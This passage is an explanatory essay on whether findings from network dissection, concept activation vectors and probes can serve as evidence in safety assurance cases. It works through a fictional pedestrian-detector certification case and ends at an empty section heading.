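# Can concept-level interpretability findings serve as certification evidence?

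## What certifiers need from evidence, and what a concept-level finding claims

Concept-level interpretability methods describe the inside of a neural network in words that people already use. A network that recognises images contains millions of unlabelled numbers. Researchers start from a named concept, such as "wheel" or "stripes", and look for some part of the network that responds to it. With language models, the concepts can be more abstract, such as "deception". Researchers developed these methods mainly to understand networks. Engineers who have to argue that a network is safe have since begun to count the results as evidence, but it is far from obvious that they should.

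### Certification and the assurance case

Certification is a formal decision by an authority or accredited body that a product meets stated requirements. For a simple product, the requirements can be a list of tests with pass marks. Nobody can list in advance every situation that a self-driving car will meet, so for such products regulators increasingly ask the maker for a safety argument as well. The United Nations adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Manufacturers must run audited safety management systems and show that their test environments, including virtual ones, are credible (UN News, 2026). The draft version also required them to submit a structured safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation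 on automated driving systems*. Japan's representative told a UN session in March that the drafts rely more on this kind of material than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (session record, GlobalAutoRegs). A maker can include findings about a network's internals in a safety argument, whereas a pass/fail test does not take them into account.

Such an argument is called an assurance case, or a safety case when its subject is safety. The international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), defines it as an auditable document that gives a "convincing and sound argument for a claim on the basis of tangible evidence" in a given context. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the brakes engage within half a second". Evidence is something an assessor can inspect, such as test results, a design document or a log. The argument is the reasoning that leads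 from the evidence to the claim, usually through smaller claims.

Engineers often draw this as a tree. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) sets out a notation in which a rectangle holds a claim, a parallelogram describes a step of reasoning, and a circle refers to an item of evidence. Other symbols record context and assumptions. A rival notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence, has similar parts with plainer names. Drawing an argument makes it easier to see where it might fail, but, as the Club points out, neither notation makes the argument true.

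The Club treats assurance arguments as generally inductive, meaning that the premises make the conclusion probable. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets a stricter standard, in which the smaller claims in each step should, if true, guarantee the larger one. Where a gap remains, it calls for an explicit "side claim" with its own evidence. For example, an argument that deals with each hazard in turn needs a side claim that the list of hazards is complete. Writing down side claims is also useful for concept-level evidence, which tends to depend heavily on unstated assumptions.

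### Activations and concepts

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit computes a number, called its activation, from the numbers in the layer before. At a layer with 512 units, every image becomes a list of 512 activations, or a point in a 512-dimensional space. (In image networks, a unit often computes its number at many positions in the picture, which produces a coarse map.) Training adjusts the network until its final output is mostly right, but nothing in ordinary training makes a particular unit stand for a concept such as "leg".

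A concept here is a property that a person can name and illustrate with examples. A concept-level finding relates a concept to the network in one of two ways. The weaker finding is that the network represents the concept, meaning that activations differ systematically between, for example, pictures with legs and pictures without. The stronger finding is that the concept affects the output. For example, pushing the activations in the "leg" direction raises the network's confidence that the picture shows a pedestrian. The weaker finding does not imply the stronger, because a network can represent a great deal that it never uses. Most of the findings at issue come from three methods: network dissection, which labels single units; concept activation vectors, which are directions in the space of activations; and probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from activations. In *Interpretability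 requirements*, Ward lists the relation between a model's structures and human concepts among the things that need explaining, and leaves open whether the structures map onto such concepts at all.

A saliency map marks the pixels that most affected one output. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) calls this a local explanation because it concerns a single prediction, whereas a global explanation concerns the model as a whole. The viewer still has to name what mattered in the marked area, which might cover both somebody's shoes and the paving slabs underneath. A concept-level finding usually covers many images and comes with a name. Both features make it attractive for an assurance case, but the name is also a risk because it is somebody's interpretation.

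A test score records how often a model's outputs were right on some set of inputs, but not why. McDermid and colleagues use the example of a clinical decision-support system to argue that performance alone is not enough to judge whether a model suits a safety-critical job. They expect regulators to want global explanations before deployment.

### A pedestrian detector

Suppose a company makes a camera system that detects pedestrians for a car's automatic brakes, and nearly everyone in its training photographs stands on a pavement. The network could do well on those photographs by learning what people look like, what pavements look like, or some mixture of the two. Testing it on photographs from the same streets would not show which it had learned, but a network that relies on pavements could miss somebody who steps into the road. So the company tells the certifier that its detector recognises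 people by their body parts and not by the pavement around them.

Written out, the case runs roughly as follows.

- Top claim: within its operational design domain, the detector finds pedestrians reliably enough for the car to brake in time.
- Context: the operational design domain, which means the stated conditions in which the system has to work. Here these are city streets, by day and night, dry or wet, at up to 50 km/h.
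- Subclaim 1: the detector finds the required share of pedestrians in tests across those conditions.
- Evidence for subclaim 1: results from a test track and from recorded city driving.
- Subclaim 2: the detector recognises people by their body parts and not by the pavement around them.
- Evidence for subclaim 2: a concept-level report in which "leg", "arm" and "head" raise the pedestrian score and "pavement" does not.
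- Argument: tests only sample the conditions. If the detector relies on body parts, its success should carry over to people in places that the tests missed, such as the middle of the road.

The company is fictional, but its situation is fairly ordinary. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) build their own method around a road-sign detector. They insist that a safety claim holds only relative to a context: the vehicle, its surroundings and the hazards present.

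Subclaim 2 states both that body parts matter to the detector and that pavement does not. Even if both are true, the detector might also rely on handbags, lamp posts, or anything else nobody thought to test. Bloomfield and Rushby's approach would require the company to add a side claim that its list of concepts is complete, and it is hard to see what evidence could support that.

Subclaim 2 could also be entirely true while the detector is unsafe. McDermid and colleagues mention a standard false positive, a life-size picture of a person in an advert on the side of a bus. Because the picture has legs, arms and a head, a detector that works by body parts may well cause the vehicle to brake for it. The same detector could miss someone under a long rain cape, who shows very few body parts. The concept-level report can at best show the certifier how the detector works, and somebody still has to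 argue that working that way is good enough.

### What an assessor looks for

An assessor reads such a case looking for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. Recordings in which the detector keeps missing people on roads without a pavement would rebut subclaim 2, or at least seriously weaken it. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between evidence and claim without showing that the claim is false. The Safety-Critical Systems Club gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 80 mph. Its speed suggests that the driver is breaking the speed limit, but that no longer follows if the road is private.

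To define "leg" for the method, the company had to supply photographs of legs, most of which show legs on a pavement. The report on the detector may therefore record a computation accurately and still be partly about pavement. The Club warns that reviewers easily attack evidence that is valid in its own right when they should attack the inference from it. Here, they should challenge what is inferred from the report, not the report itself.

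*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar and Hunter, 2025) sorts real examples of defeaters into seven broad categories, because the search for them had lacked structure. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes that reviewers record their reasons for raising each defeater and for dismissing it. Its examples include known limitations of the evaluation method and a mismatch between the scope of the evidence and the claim, both of which apply to the leg photographs.

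How much does a defeater cost? For Bloomfield and Rushby, it is not enough that evidence supports a claim. It must discriminate between the claim and its negation. They describe a measure due to Kemeny and Oppenheim. Let $p$ be the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and $q$ the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The weight of the evidence is then

$$\frac{p - q}{p + q}.$$

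A result near zero means weak evidence, and a negative one means counter-evidence. As a made-up example, if a detector that works by body parts would produce the favourable report with probability 0.9, and one that relies on pavement would produce it with probability 0.1, the measure is 0.8. If the leg photographs are full of pavement, the second probability might be closer to 0.8, and the measure would drop to about 0.06, even though the certifier would receive the same report.

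For most evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby do not recommend numbers and are content with "low", "medium" and "high", so long as somebody has asked how likely the result would be if the claim were false. They don't expect an author to remove every doubt, but somebody should have found and examined the doubts that remain and decided to accept them. Certifiers can accept imperfect evidence on those terms.

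### Five questions for any evidence

Checklists for evidence overlap a good deal. The Safety-Critical Systems Club has reviewers look at coverage, dependency and relevance, among other things. ISO/IEC/IEEE require every item of evidence to come with a statement of its scope, uncertainty and assumptions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds reproducibility and recency. Five questions cover most of these criteria.

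1. Is it relevant to the claim? The commonest trap is a change of version. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a test procedure that engineers had validated only against the previous version of a system, and conclude that, without further information, this evidence is worth nothing for requirements that have since changed. A concept-level report describes one set of trained weights. If the company retrains its detector next month, the report describes a network that is no longer in the car.

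2. Does it measure what it says? This is where the leg photographs do their damage. The Club notes that when evidence comes out of a tool, the qualification of the tool becomes an issue in itself, and its notation lets an author attach a separate argument for trusting an item of evidence. An interpretability method is a tool in this sense. A certifier would want grounds for believing that "leg" in the report means leg.

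3. Can another party reproduce it? A second laboratory, with the same network and its own photographs of legs, should reach the same conclusion. If it does not, the first report reflected the choice of photographs, or plain luck, at least as much as it reflected the detector.

4. How much of the operational design domain does it cover? The company promised night and rain. If its concept photographs all show people in sunshine, the report supports a narrower claim than the one in the case. Shrinking the claim to fit the evidence is allowed, but only up to a point: the Club's example of going too far is a system that is "safe on Tuesdays".

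5. Is it independent of the other evidence? Two items that rest on the same flawed model of the system can go wrong together. Concept-level evidence has some promise here, since it looks at the inside of the network where tests look at the output. The promise evaporates if the concept photographs and the test images come from the same collection, with everybody standing on the same pavements.

Most published safety cases do not meet this standard. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that many of the safety cases in them do not state how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence is, or how much it covers. It would be unfair to hold only concept-level reports to this standard. There is also much less experience with such reports. Only six of the reviewed studies explicitly use evidence about a model's internal mechanisms, while about forty use tests or other observations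 of behaviour.

### Proving, supporting, finding faults

How good the answers have to be depends on what the company wants the report to do.

The most demanding use is to prove a claim. The report would then have to be enough, by itself, to establish subclaim 2, that the detector ignores the pavement. This requires all five answers to be good, and a favourable report to be very unlikely for a detector that relies on pavement.

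A report can also support a claim that rests mainly on other evidence. For example, the company may have filmed a few hundred people crossing roads of every kind, with and without pavements, and the detector found nearly all of them. The concept-level report adds a reason to expect the same result on the next road. Without it, the certifier would be somewhat less confident, but the other evidence would still support the claim. Relevance and independence matter most here, because a report that repeats the errors of the tests adds nothing to them. The danger is that a certifier may read too much into a named concept. McDermid and colleagues warn that people place unjustified trust in interpretations that look more rigorous and complete than they are.

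The third use is to find faults. Ward lists exposing weaknesses in a model and gaps in its data among the purposes of interpretability. Suppose the finding had been the opposite, that "pavement" raises the pedestrian score. An engineer would then collect pictures of people on bare roads and run the detector on them. If the detector fails, those pictures are the evidence, and nobody needs to trust the concept method any longer. If it works, the company has lost only an afternoon, so a method that is wrong fairly often can still be useful for finding faults.

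When a company reports that it searched for faults and found none, how much this supports the claim depends on how sensitive its method is. If the method never raises a false alarm but catches half of all real faults, a clean result scores about 0.33 on the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure. If it catches nine in ten, the score is about 0.82. A company that does not know its method's catch rate cannot say how strongly a clean result supports the claim.

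## How network dissection, concept activation vectors and probes work

To interpret a concept-level report on the pedestrian detector, a certifier needs to know how the analyst produced its numbers. Network dissection, concept activation vectors and probes are all applied to a trained network without changing its weights. The analyst runs labelled images or texts through the network and compares the resulting activations with the labels.

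### Network dissection

Researchers had often interpreted units by looking at the images that activated them most and describing what these had in common. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou et al., 2017) replaced that judgement with a measurement against a large set of labelled images.

Bau and colleagues' image set, Broden, merges five existing collections and covers scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels come with an outline showing which pixels belong to, for example, a leg, but labels for scenes and textures apply to the whole picture. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The researchers dropped positional distinctions such as "left" and kept only labels with at least ten images.

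They then scored every unit on how well its activation map outlines each concept:

1. Run all the images through the network and collect the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all the images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its picture and mark the area above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked area with the labelled area for each concept.
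5. If the best match scores above 0.04, call the unit a detector for that concept.

The score in steps 4 and 5 is the intersection over union, or overlap score:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the set of pixels in image $x$ where the activation of unit $k$ is above its threshold, and $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels that people labelled with concept $c$. The numerator counts pixels in both sets, and the denominator counts pixels in either. The sums run over images with labels in the same category as $c$. A score of 1 means the two sets are identical in every image, and 0 means they never overlap.

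The cut-off of 0.04 is low. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of networks stable. That stability supports their purpose, which was to compare networks. But a certifier has only one network to assess, and a different cut-off can add "leg detectors" to the report or remove them.

The 0.5% threshold also prevents the method from detecting large concepts. Suppose the company runs the method on its own fully labelled street photographs, in which pavement covers a fifth of all pixels. A unit that responds only to pavement is above its threshold on about 0.5% of the pixels, so its best possible score is 0.005 / 0.20 = 0.025, which is too low to count as a pavement detector. With these settings, no concept that covers more than an eighth of the pixels can pass. The company wants to show that its network does not rely on pavement, but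 this method could hardly have found a pavement unit even if one existed.

Bau and colleagues tested the labels from network dissection on AlexNet, an early image network, which they had trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. Online raters looked at the image patches that activated a unit most and decided whether a phrase described most of them. The automatic labels did best in the last of the five layers tested. Raters there agreed with an earlier human description for 194 of the 256 units, and the comparison left out the rest. For those 194 units, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, while a second group of raters accepted 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden has few names for the simple patterns that matter there. Some of the disagreements are easy to understand, such as a unit that the method labelled "chequered" where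 people had written "windows".

Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units are more interpretable than random mixtures of units. They replaced the 256 units of the last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them, which amounts to rotating the activation space. The next layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the network's answers need not change, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also concluded that units are significantly more interpretable than one would expect of an arbitrary set of axes.

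This suggests that the labels are more than chance matches. But a report on the rotated network would list only a fifth as many concepts, even though that network holds the same information and gives the same answers. If "pavement" is missing from a report, the network may still hold that information, spread over many units. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), also describes how single units often respond strongly to several concepts that people would consider unrelated. Network dissection as Bau and colleagues ran it keeps only the best-scoring label for each unit.

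### Concept activation vectors

If a network can spread a concept over many units, it makes sense to look for a direction in the activation space instead. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the concept activation vector (CAV) for this purpose in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The analyst collects some pictures that show the concept and some random ones, without having to outline the concept in any of them. The concept need not be among the classes the network learned to recognise. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues used just 30 pictures from a search engine.

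At a chosen layer, each picture becomes a point in activation space. The analyst trains a linear classifier to separate the concept pictures from the random ones with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector (CAV) is perpendicular to that boundary and points towards the concept pictures.

Such a boundary nearly always exists, whatever the pictures show. In a layer with 512 activations, a linear classifier can perfectly separate almost any two groups of 30 pictures, and Kim and colleagues point out that random pictures also yield a CAV. The analyst should therefore test the classifier on pictures it has not seen. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, use only CAVs whose classifiers get at least 90% of such pictures right. Even then, the method relies on assumptions, two of which Nicolson (2024) lists in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*: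 that the concept corresponds to a straight direction, and that a picture either contains the concept or does not. The second assumption fits "leg" fairly well but would fit "dim light" badly.

A CAV by itself only describes how the network represents the pictures. To find out whether the concept affects the output, Kim and colleagues take pictures of one class, such as zebras, and calculate for each of them how the class score would respond to a tiny step along the CAV. This is the directional derivative:

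$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v$$

In this formula, $f_l(x)$ is the activations of picture $x$ at layer $l$, $v$ is the CAV for concept $C$, and $h_{l,k}$ is the part of the network that turns those activations into the score for class $k$. The gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ gives the rate at which the class score changes with each activation. Its dot product with $v$ is the sum of these rates, each weighted by the matching component of the concept direction.

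The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of the class's pictures for which the result is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{n_{+}}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of pictures of the class and $n_{+}$ is the number of those with a positive directional derivative. Only the sign counts, so a strong push and a barely measurable one contribute equally. Kim and colleagues mention that one could take the size into account as well. A variant in *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) shifts the activations along the concept direction and measures what happens to the prediction.

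Since random pictures also yield a CAV, Kim and colleagues added a significance test. They train the CAV many times, typically 500, with new random pictures each time, and use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. They also use a stricter significance level to account for testing multiple hypotheses. Nicolson and colleagues reduce the computation by training only 30 CAVs per concept. They compare these with CAVs made only from random pictures, whose average score is often very close to 0.5, and require a p-value below 0.01.

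With 500 runs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant in this test. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, an average of 0.515 gives a p-value of about 0.001. More importantly, every run uses the same concept pictures. If all the company's leg photographs show legs on a pavement, all 500 CAVs will point partly towards pavement, and the leg score will easily pass the test.

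To catch such problems, Kim and colleagues suggest sorting other pictures by how closely they match the CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes. If the company sorted its street photographs by the "leg" CAV and empty pavements came near the top, it would know it needed better photographs of legs.

The method's first results came from two widely used image networks. Many of the scores were expected, such as those showing that "red" mattered for fire engines and "striped" for zebras. Others revealed biases in the data. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the network to recognise gender. The significance test was also useful, because it filtered out a high score that "dotted" had for zebras at one layer.

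### The diabetic retinopathy demonstration

Kim and colleagues also tried the method on a network that assessed diabetic retinopathy, a treatable disease of the retina that can cause blindness. The network graded its severity from photographs of the eye, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the most severe form). Their concepts were the signs doctors look for when grading these photographs, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels or scars from laser treatment.

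At grade 4, the TCAV scores were high for the signs that doctors use and low for a sign irrelevant to the diagnosis. At grade 1, the scores partly diverged from medical practice, because a type of aneurysm that points to a higher grade had a relatively high score. This is consistent with the network's errors, since it often misclassified grade 1 as grade 2. The doctor whom Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this type of aneurysm less importance at grade 1.

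The result at grade 4 is reassuring but not very strong evidence. A network that used both the proper signs and something irrelevant, such as a mark left by the camera, could produce the same scores, because nobody had defined a concept for the mark. The result at grade 1 seems more useful. The error counts had already shown that something was wrong, and the concept scores suggested a plausible cause. Kim and colleagues did not change the network to see whether the errors became rarer, so the cause remained a hypothesis, though one that would still help an engineer looking for faults.

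### Probes

The linear classifier that yields a CAV is a probe. In a probing study, the analyst reports the classifier's accuracy, which supports the weaker finding that the network represents a concept. In TCAV, the analyst takes the classifier's direction and measures its effect on the output. The resulting score is meant to support the stronger finding that the concept affects the output.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers that take readings at many places in a network without disturbing it. The analyst freezes the network, records the activations $h$ at some layer, and trains a classifier of the form

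$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the probe's own weights and the softmax function turns the results into probabilities. Training a linear probe is a convex problem, which means that there are no false optima to get stuck in, and two analysts with the same data should arrive at practically the same probe. The last step is to measure accuracy on examples that played no part in the training.

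Alain and Bengio trained their own probes to predict the same 1,000 image classes as the network itself, rather than human concepts, to see how the network's answer develops from layer to layer. In ResNet-50, a well-known image network, the probe's error was 99% at the input and fell almost steadily to 31% after the last block of layers. They noted that an analyst could train probes on any other set of labels, and most later studies have done so.

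They also used probes to find a fault in a network that they had deliberately made far too deep. It had 128 layers and could be trained only because a shortcut bypassed the first half. The probes showed that the first half remained unused, with no useful signal passing through it. The training error alone would not have revealed this.

A language-model probe might use activations to predict a word's part of speech or whether a statement is deceptive. Instead of training a classifier, analysts sometimes subtract the average activation for one set of prompts from the average for a contrasting set. The difference is a direction, much like a CAV, and a new input's position along that direction is its score.

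A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without a point of comparison. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a hypothetical probe score of 87.8 is high or low. A lower bound could be the score from always giving the most common answer, and an upper bound could be the score of a model trained to predict the property directly, without using the probed network. Tougher baselines use a network with random weights or examples with random labels.

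The choice of layer matters because concepts appear at different depths. Kim and colleagues found that colours are easy to separate throughout a network, whereas objects and people become easier to separate in later layers. Early layers also tend to have a very large number of activations, and a probe given too many can fit its training examples by chance. In one network that Alain and Bengio studied, some points had more than 400,000 activations, and they trained each probe on a random 1,000 of them.

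A linear probe on 512 activations with a yes-or-no answer has 513 adjustable numbers, and adding one hidden layer of 256 units raises that to about 131,600. A larger probe can find information that the network stores in a more complicated form, and some of the researchers whom Belinkov reviews argue for using the most complex probe available because it gives the best estimate of how much information is there. But a large probe needs more training data, and it may also "learn the task" itself, as *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) puts it, so that its accuracy reflects the probe's abilities rather than the network's. Most current advice favours small probes. Barez and colleagues recommend the least expressive probe that will do the job, and advise caution where only a larger one succeeds.

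The same survey lists auditing a model for sensitive information, early detection and generating hypotheses as appropriate uses of probing, and evaluating a model's safety from probing results as an inappropriate use. This is advice, not an experimental finding, but it comes from researchers who are broadly sympathetic to the method, and it fits the distinction between finding faults and proving claims.

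### Finding concepts without labels

All three methods can find only concepts that somebody has already thought of and labelled. Sparse autoencoders find features first, and the labels come afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of "features", of which only a few may be active at a time. In the standard version, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for feature activity. A person or an automated system then looks at the inputs that activate a feature most and names it. This might reveal concepts that nobody thought to test, such as handbags or lamp posts. But the name is still an interpretation, and according to Barez and colleagues, 10–50% of the features in a poorly tuned autoencoder may never or almost never activate.

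### Three scores for the pedestrian detector

Suppose the company applies all three methods to the concept "leg". All the numbers below are invented.

**Overlap score.** The company has 1,000 labelled street photographs with 100,000 pixels each, or 100 million pixels altogether. Unit 137 is above its threshold on 0.5% of them, which is 500,000 pixels. Legs cover 600,000 pixels, and 100,000 pixels belong to both areas. The score is

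$$\frac{100{,}000}{500{,}000 + 600{,}000 - 100{,}000} = 0.10$$

This is well above 0.04, so the report lists unit 137 as a leg detector. The number shows only that, in these 1,000 photographs, the area where unit 137 is most active and the area labelled "leg" overlap by 10% of their combined size.

Only a fifth of the unit's active area is leg. Suppose that 300,000 of its active pixels lie on pavement, which covers 20 million pixels in total. The overlap score for pavement is then 300,000 / 20,200,000, or about 0.015. The unit is active on three times as much pavement as leg, but the report still labels it a leg detector. The label has some basis, because legs make up 0.6% of the photographs and 20% of the active area, which is 33 times their share, while pavement has only three times its share. However, the label alone doesn't show how much of the active area each concept covers or how common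 each concept is in the photographs.

**TCAV score.** For simplicity, suppose a layer has only two activations and a "leg" CAV of (0.8, 0.6). For one picture of a pedestrian, the gradient is (0.5, −0.2). The directional derivative is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−0.2) = 0.28, which is positive, so the picture counts. For another picture, the gradient is (−0.1, 0.1) and the derivative is −0.02, so the picture does not count. The company repeats this for 200 pictures and gets a positive result for 164, so the TCAV score is 164 / 200 = 0.82. This means that, at this layer, a very small step in the direction that separates the company's leg photographs from its random photographs would raise the pedestrian score for 82% of these 200 pictures.

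The score does not measure the size of the effect, so it does not show that legs account for 82% of the decision, or even that they matter a great deal. The company also claims that pavement does not matter, and here a TCAV score is even harder to interpret. A score of 0.51 for "pavement", for example, could mean that pavement has no influence, or that it strongly raises the pedestrian score in about half of the pictures, perhaps those taken by day, and strongly lowers it in the rest. A detector of the second kind would be dangerous even though its TCAV score would look neutral.

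The company trains a linear probe on 1,600 pictures to predict whether legs are visible, and tests it on another 400, half of which show legs. The probe is right on 372, or 93%. The company can state this result as "From the activations at this layer, a linear classifier could tell whether legs were visible in 93% of 400 new pictures, compared with 50% for guessing." The comparison with guessing is essential because if 360 of the 400 pictures had shown legs, a probe that always answered "yes" would have been right on 90%.

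A probe for pavement might well be just as accurate, but that would not show that the detector relies on pavement. Subclaim 2 of the company's safety case was that the detector recognises people by their body parts, not by the pavement around them. None of the three sentences comes very close to that claim.

### What an assessor would need to see

Each score depends on the analyst's choices, and another analyst could reasonably have chosen differently. An assessor needs a record of those choices to repeat or judge a finding.

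| Choice | Network dissection | CAV and TCAV score | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept examples | Image set, list of labels, rules for merging labels | Concept pictures, their number and source | Labelled examples, their number and source |
| Examples for comparison | Other regions and images in the set | Random pictures, or pictures known to lack the concept | Examples without the concept, and their share of the total |
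| Place in the network | Layer and units | Layer | Layer, and any reduction in the number of activations |
| Fitting | Activation threshold (originally the top 0.5%) | Type of linear classifier, minimum accuracy on new pictures | Size of the probe, division into training and test data |
| Inputs behind the score | Images with labels of the same category | Pictures of the class under study | Test examples |
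| Rule for reporting | Overlap cut-off (originally 0.04), number of labels per unit | Number of runs, comparison value, significance level | Lower and upper bounds for comparison |

Nicolson and colleagues examined CAVs for a network that diagnoses skin cancer and found that the choice of comparison pictures can substantially change what a CAV means. They tried both random images and images known to lack the medical sign in question. The company faces the same choice with its pedestrian detector. If it compares its leg photographs with random pictures of fruit, furniture and mountains, the resulting direction will represent streets in general, including the pavement. If it compares them with photographs of empty pavements, much of the pavement should cancel out. Kim and colleagues recommend a similar comparison between two related concepts, which they call a relative CAV.

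The choice of layer can also make a TCAV score meaningless. In some networks, the steps after a late layer are purely linear, so the gradient is the same for every picture. The directional derivative is then positive for all pictures or for none, so the TCAV score of a single CAV is exactly 1 or 0, as Nicolson and colleagues point out. A certifier who did not know this might mistake a score of 1 for strong evidence.

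The record should also include the versions that the company tried but did not report. Trying another version takes little time. When training probes, Alain and Bengio could read about 6,000 stored examples per second, compared with about 100 per second when they had to run the network. Ten layers, three sets of comparison pictures and two types of classifier give 60 versions of the "leg" score. If legs had no effect and the versions were independent, there would still be a 45% chance that at least one of them passed a test at the 0.01 level. The versions are not independent, so the true figure is probably lower. For "pavement", by contrast, the company is hoping for a result that is not significant, and with 60 versions to choose from it will probably find one.

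## What theory says a concept-level finding can and cannot establish

The company's concept-level report contains scores for "leg", "arm", "head" and "pavement". To get from these scores to subclaim 2, that the detector relies on body parts and not on pavement, the company has to make four inferences:

1. A classifier can find "leg" in the activations, so the detector uses legs.
2. Body parts matter more than anything else on the company's list, so the detector relies on body parts.
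3. An explanation in terms of body parts fits what the detector does, so it is the right explanation.
4. The search for "pavement" found nothing, so pavement plays no part.

None of these is valid as it stands. Each needs a side claim with its own evidence.

### Information that a network holds but does not use

Training a probe requires a network's activations and concept labels, but not the network's answers. Belinkov calls this disconnect a main limitation of probing. If someone replaced the weights in every layer after the probed one with random numbers, the network would be useless but the probe would be just as accurate. The probe's accuracy therefore cannot show whether the later layers use the information.

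It may seem odd that a network would hold information it has no use for. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present in new sentences with 82% accuracy for the simplest network, compared with 50% for guessing. For the same network trained on an equally large set of mixed tenses, the figure was also 82%. (The automatic sorting by tense was only about 89% accurate, so a few present-tense sentences probably remained.)

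Most of this information came from word vectors pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to 61%, again with or without mixed tenses. Many image networks also start from weights trained for another purpose, so a company that finds "leg" in its detector may have found something that was there before the network was trained to detect pedestrians.

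Belinkov's review cites evidence both for and against the idea that models use the properties probes detect. In one study, researchers used a probe to adjust a language model's activations, and the model became better at matching verbs to their subjects, so it was evidently using what the probe had found. In another, removing properties that probes had detected with high accuracy did not necessarily reduce performance much. More recently, *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found an overlap of only about 12% between the features that a truth probe weights most and those that the model's answer is most sensitive to.

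Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, offer a mathematical reason for such mismatches. They study probes that predict a number, such as a person's year of birth. One can divide the activation space into uncorrelated directions, and the probe's weight on each direction $v$ is then

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}_{vf}}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where $\mathrm{cov}_{vf}$ is the covariance between the activations along $v$ and the target $f$, $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance along $v$, $n$ is the number of examples, and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights, which many analysts set to zero.

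Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the target. A second direction hardly varies, with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001, perhaps by chance. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the second direction. If the network ignores that direction, pushing the activations along the probe will have almost no effect, even though the probe predicts well. With $\lambda/n = 0.1$, the weights become 0.45 and 0.01, so the probe points almost entirely along the first direction.

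Emneby and colleagues found this pattern in the language model Llama-2-7B. They replaced the component of one person's activations along the probe's direction with another person's, which should have shifted the model's guess about the decade of birth. With the unpenalised probe, the error relative to the second person's decade was 13.7, the same as without any change. A penalised probe predicted less accurately but reduced that error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 of a direction chosen specifically for its effect on the output. They measured prediction on the same 8,000 examples they had used for fitting, so some of the unpenalised probe's accuracy was probably due to overfitting. Overfitting cannot explain their second experiment, in which a small network gave the same result on a complete set of possible inputs.

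Their remedy is to choose the penalty that gives the most faithful effect on the output. This is sensible, but the company would have to intervene on the network and then confirm the effect on fresh pictures. It would also have an incentive to apply the remedy unevenly, because it wants a "leg" direction that affects the output and a "pavement" direction that doesn't, and an unpenalised probe might well supply the second. A CAV is also the direction of a linear classifier, so TCAV scores may have the same weakness, although Emneby and colleagues did not test them.

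### Concepts that nobody listed

A concept-level report covers only the concepts someone has listed, and Belinkov adds that analysts have to choose properties they already expect to matter. This is a problem for a safety case because the engineers who wrote the company's list probably also chose the training photographs. Anything they did not think of will be missing from both the tests and the concept list.

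A listed concept can also be a proxy for an unlisted one, much as "leg" can be a proxy for pavement. Ravichander and colleagues note that a successful probe shows only that the network encodes something correlated with the property, not what that something is or how many such things there are. The company could add "shoe" to its list, but other unlisted candidates would always remain, such as the shadow at a person's feet.

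Belinkov describes one attempt to avoid fixed lists, in which researchers let an algorithm group the activations. Some groups matched familiar categories, such as whether a word refers to a person, while others matched categories that common datasets do not label. This is encouraging for engineers looking for faults, but the resulting list may still be incomplete because the algorithm can miss categories.

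### Several explanations for the same network

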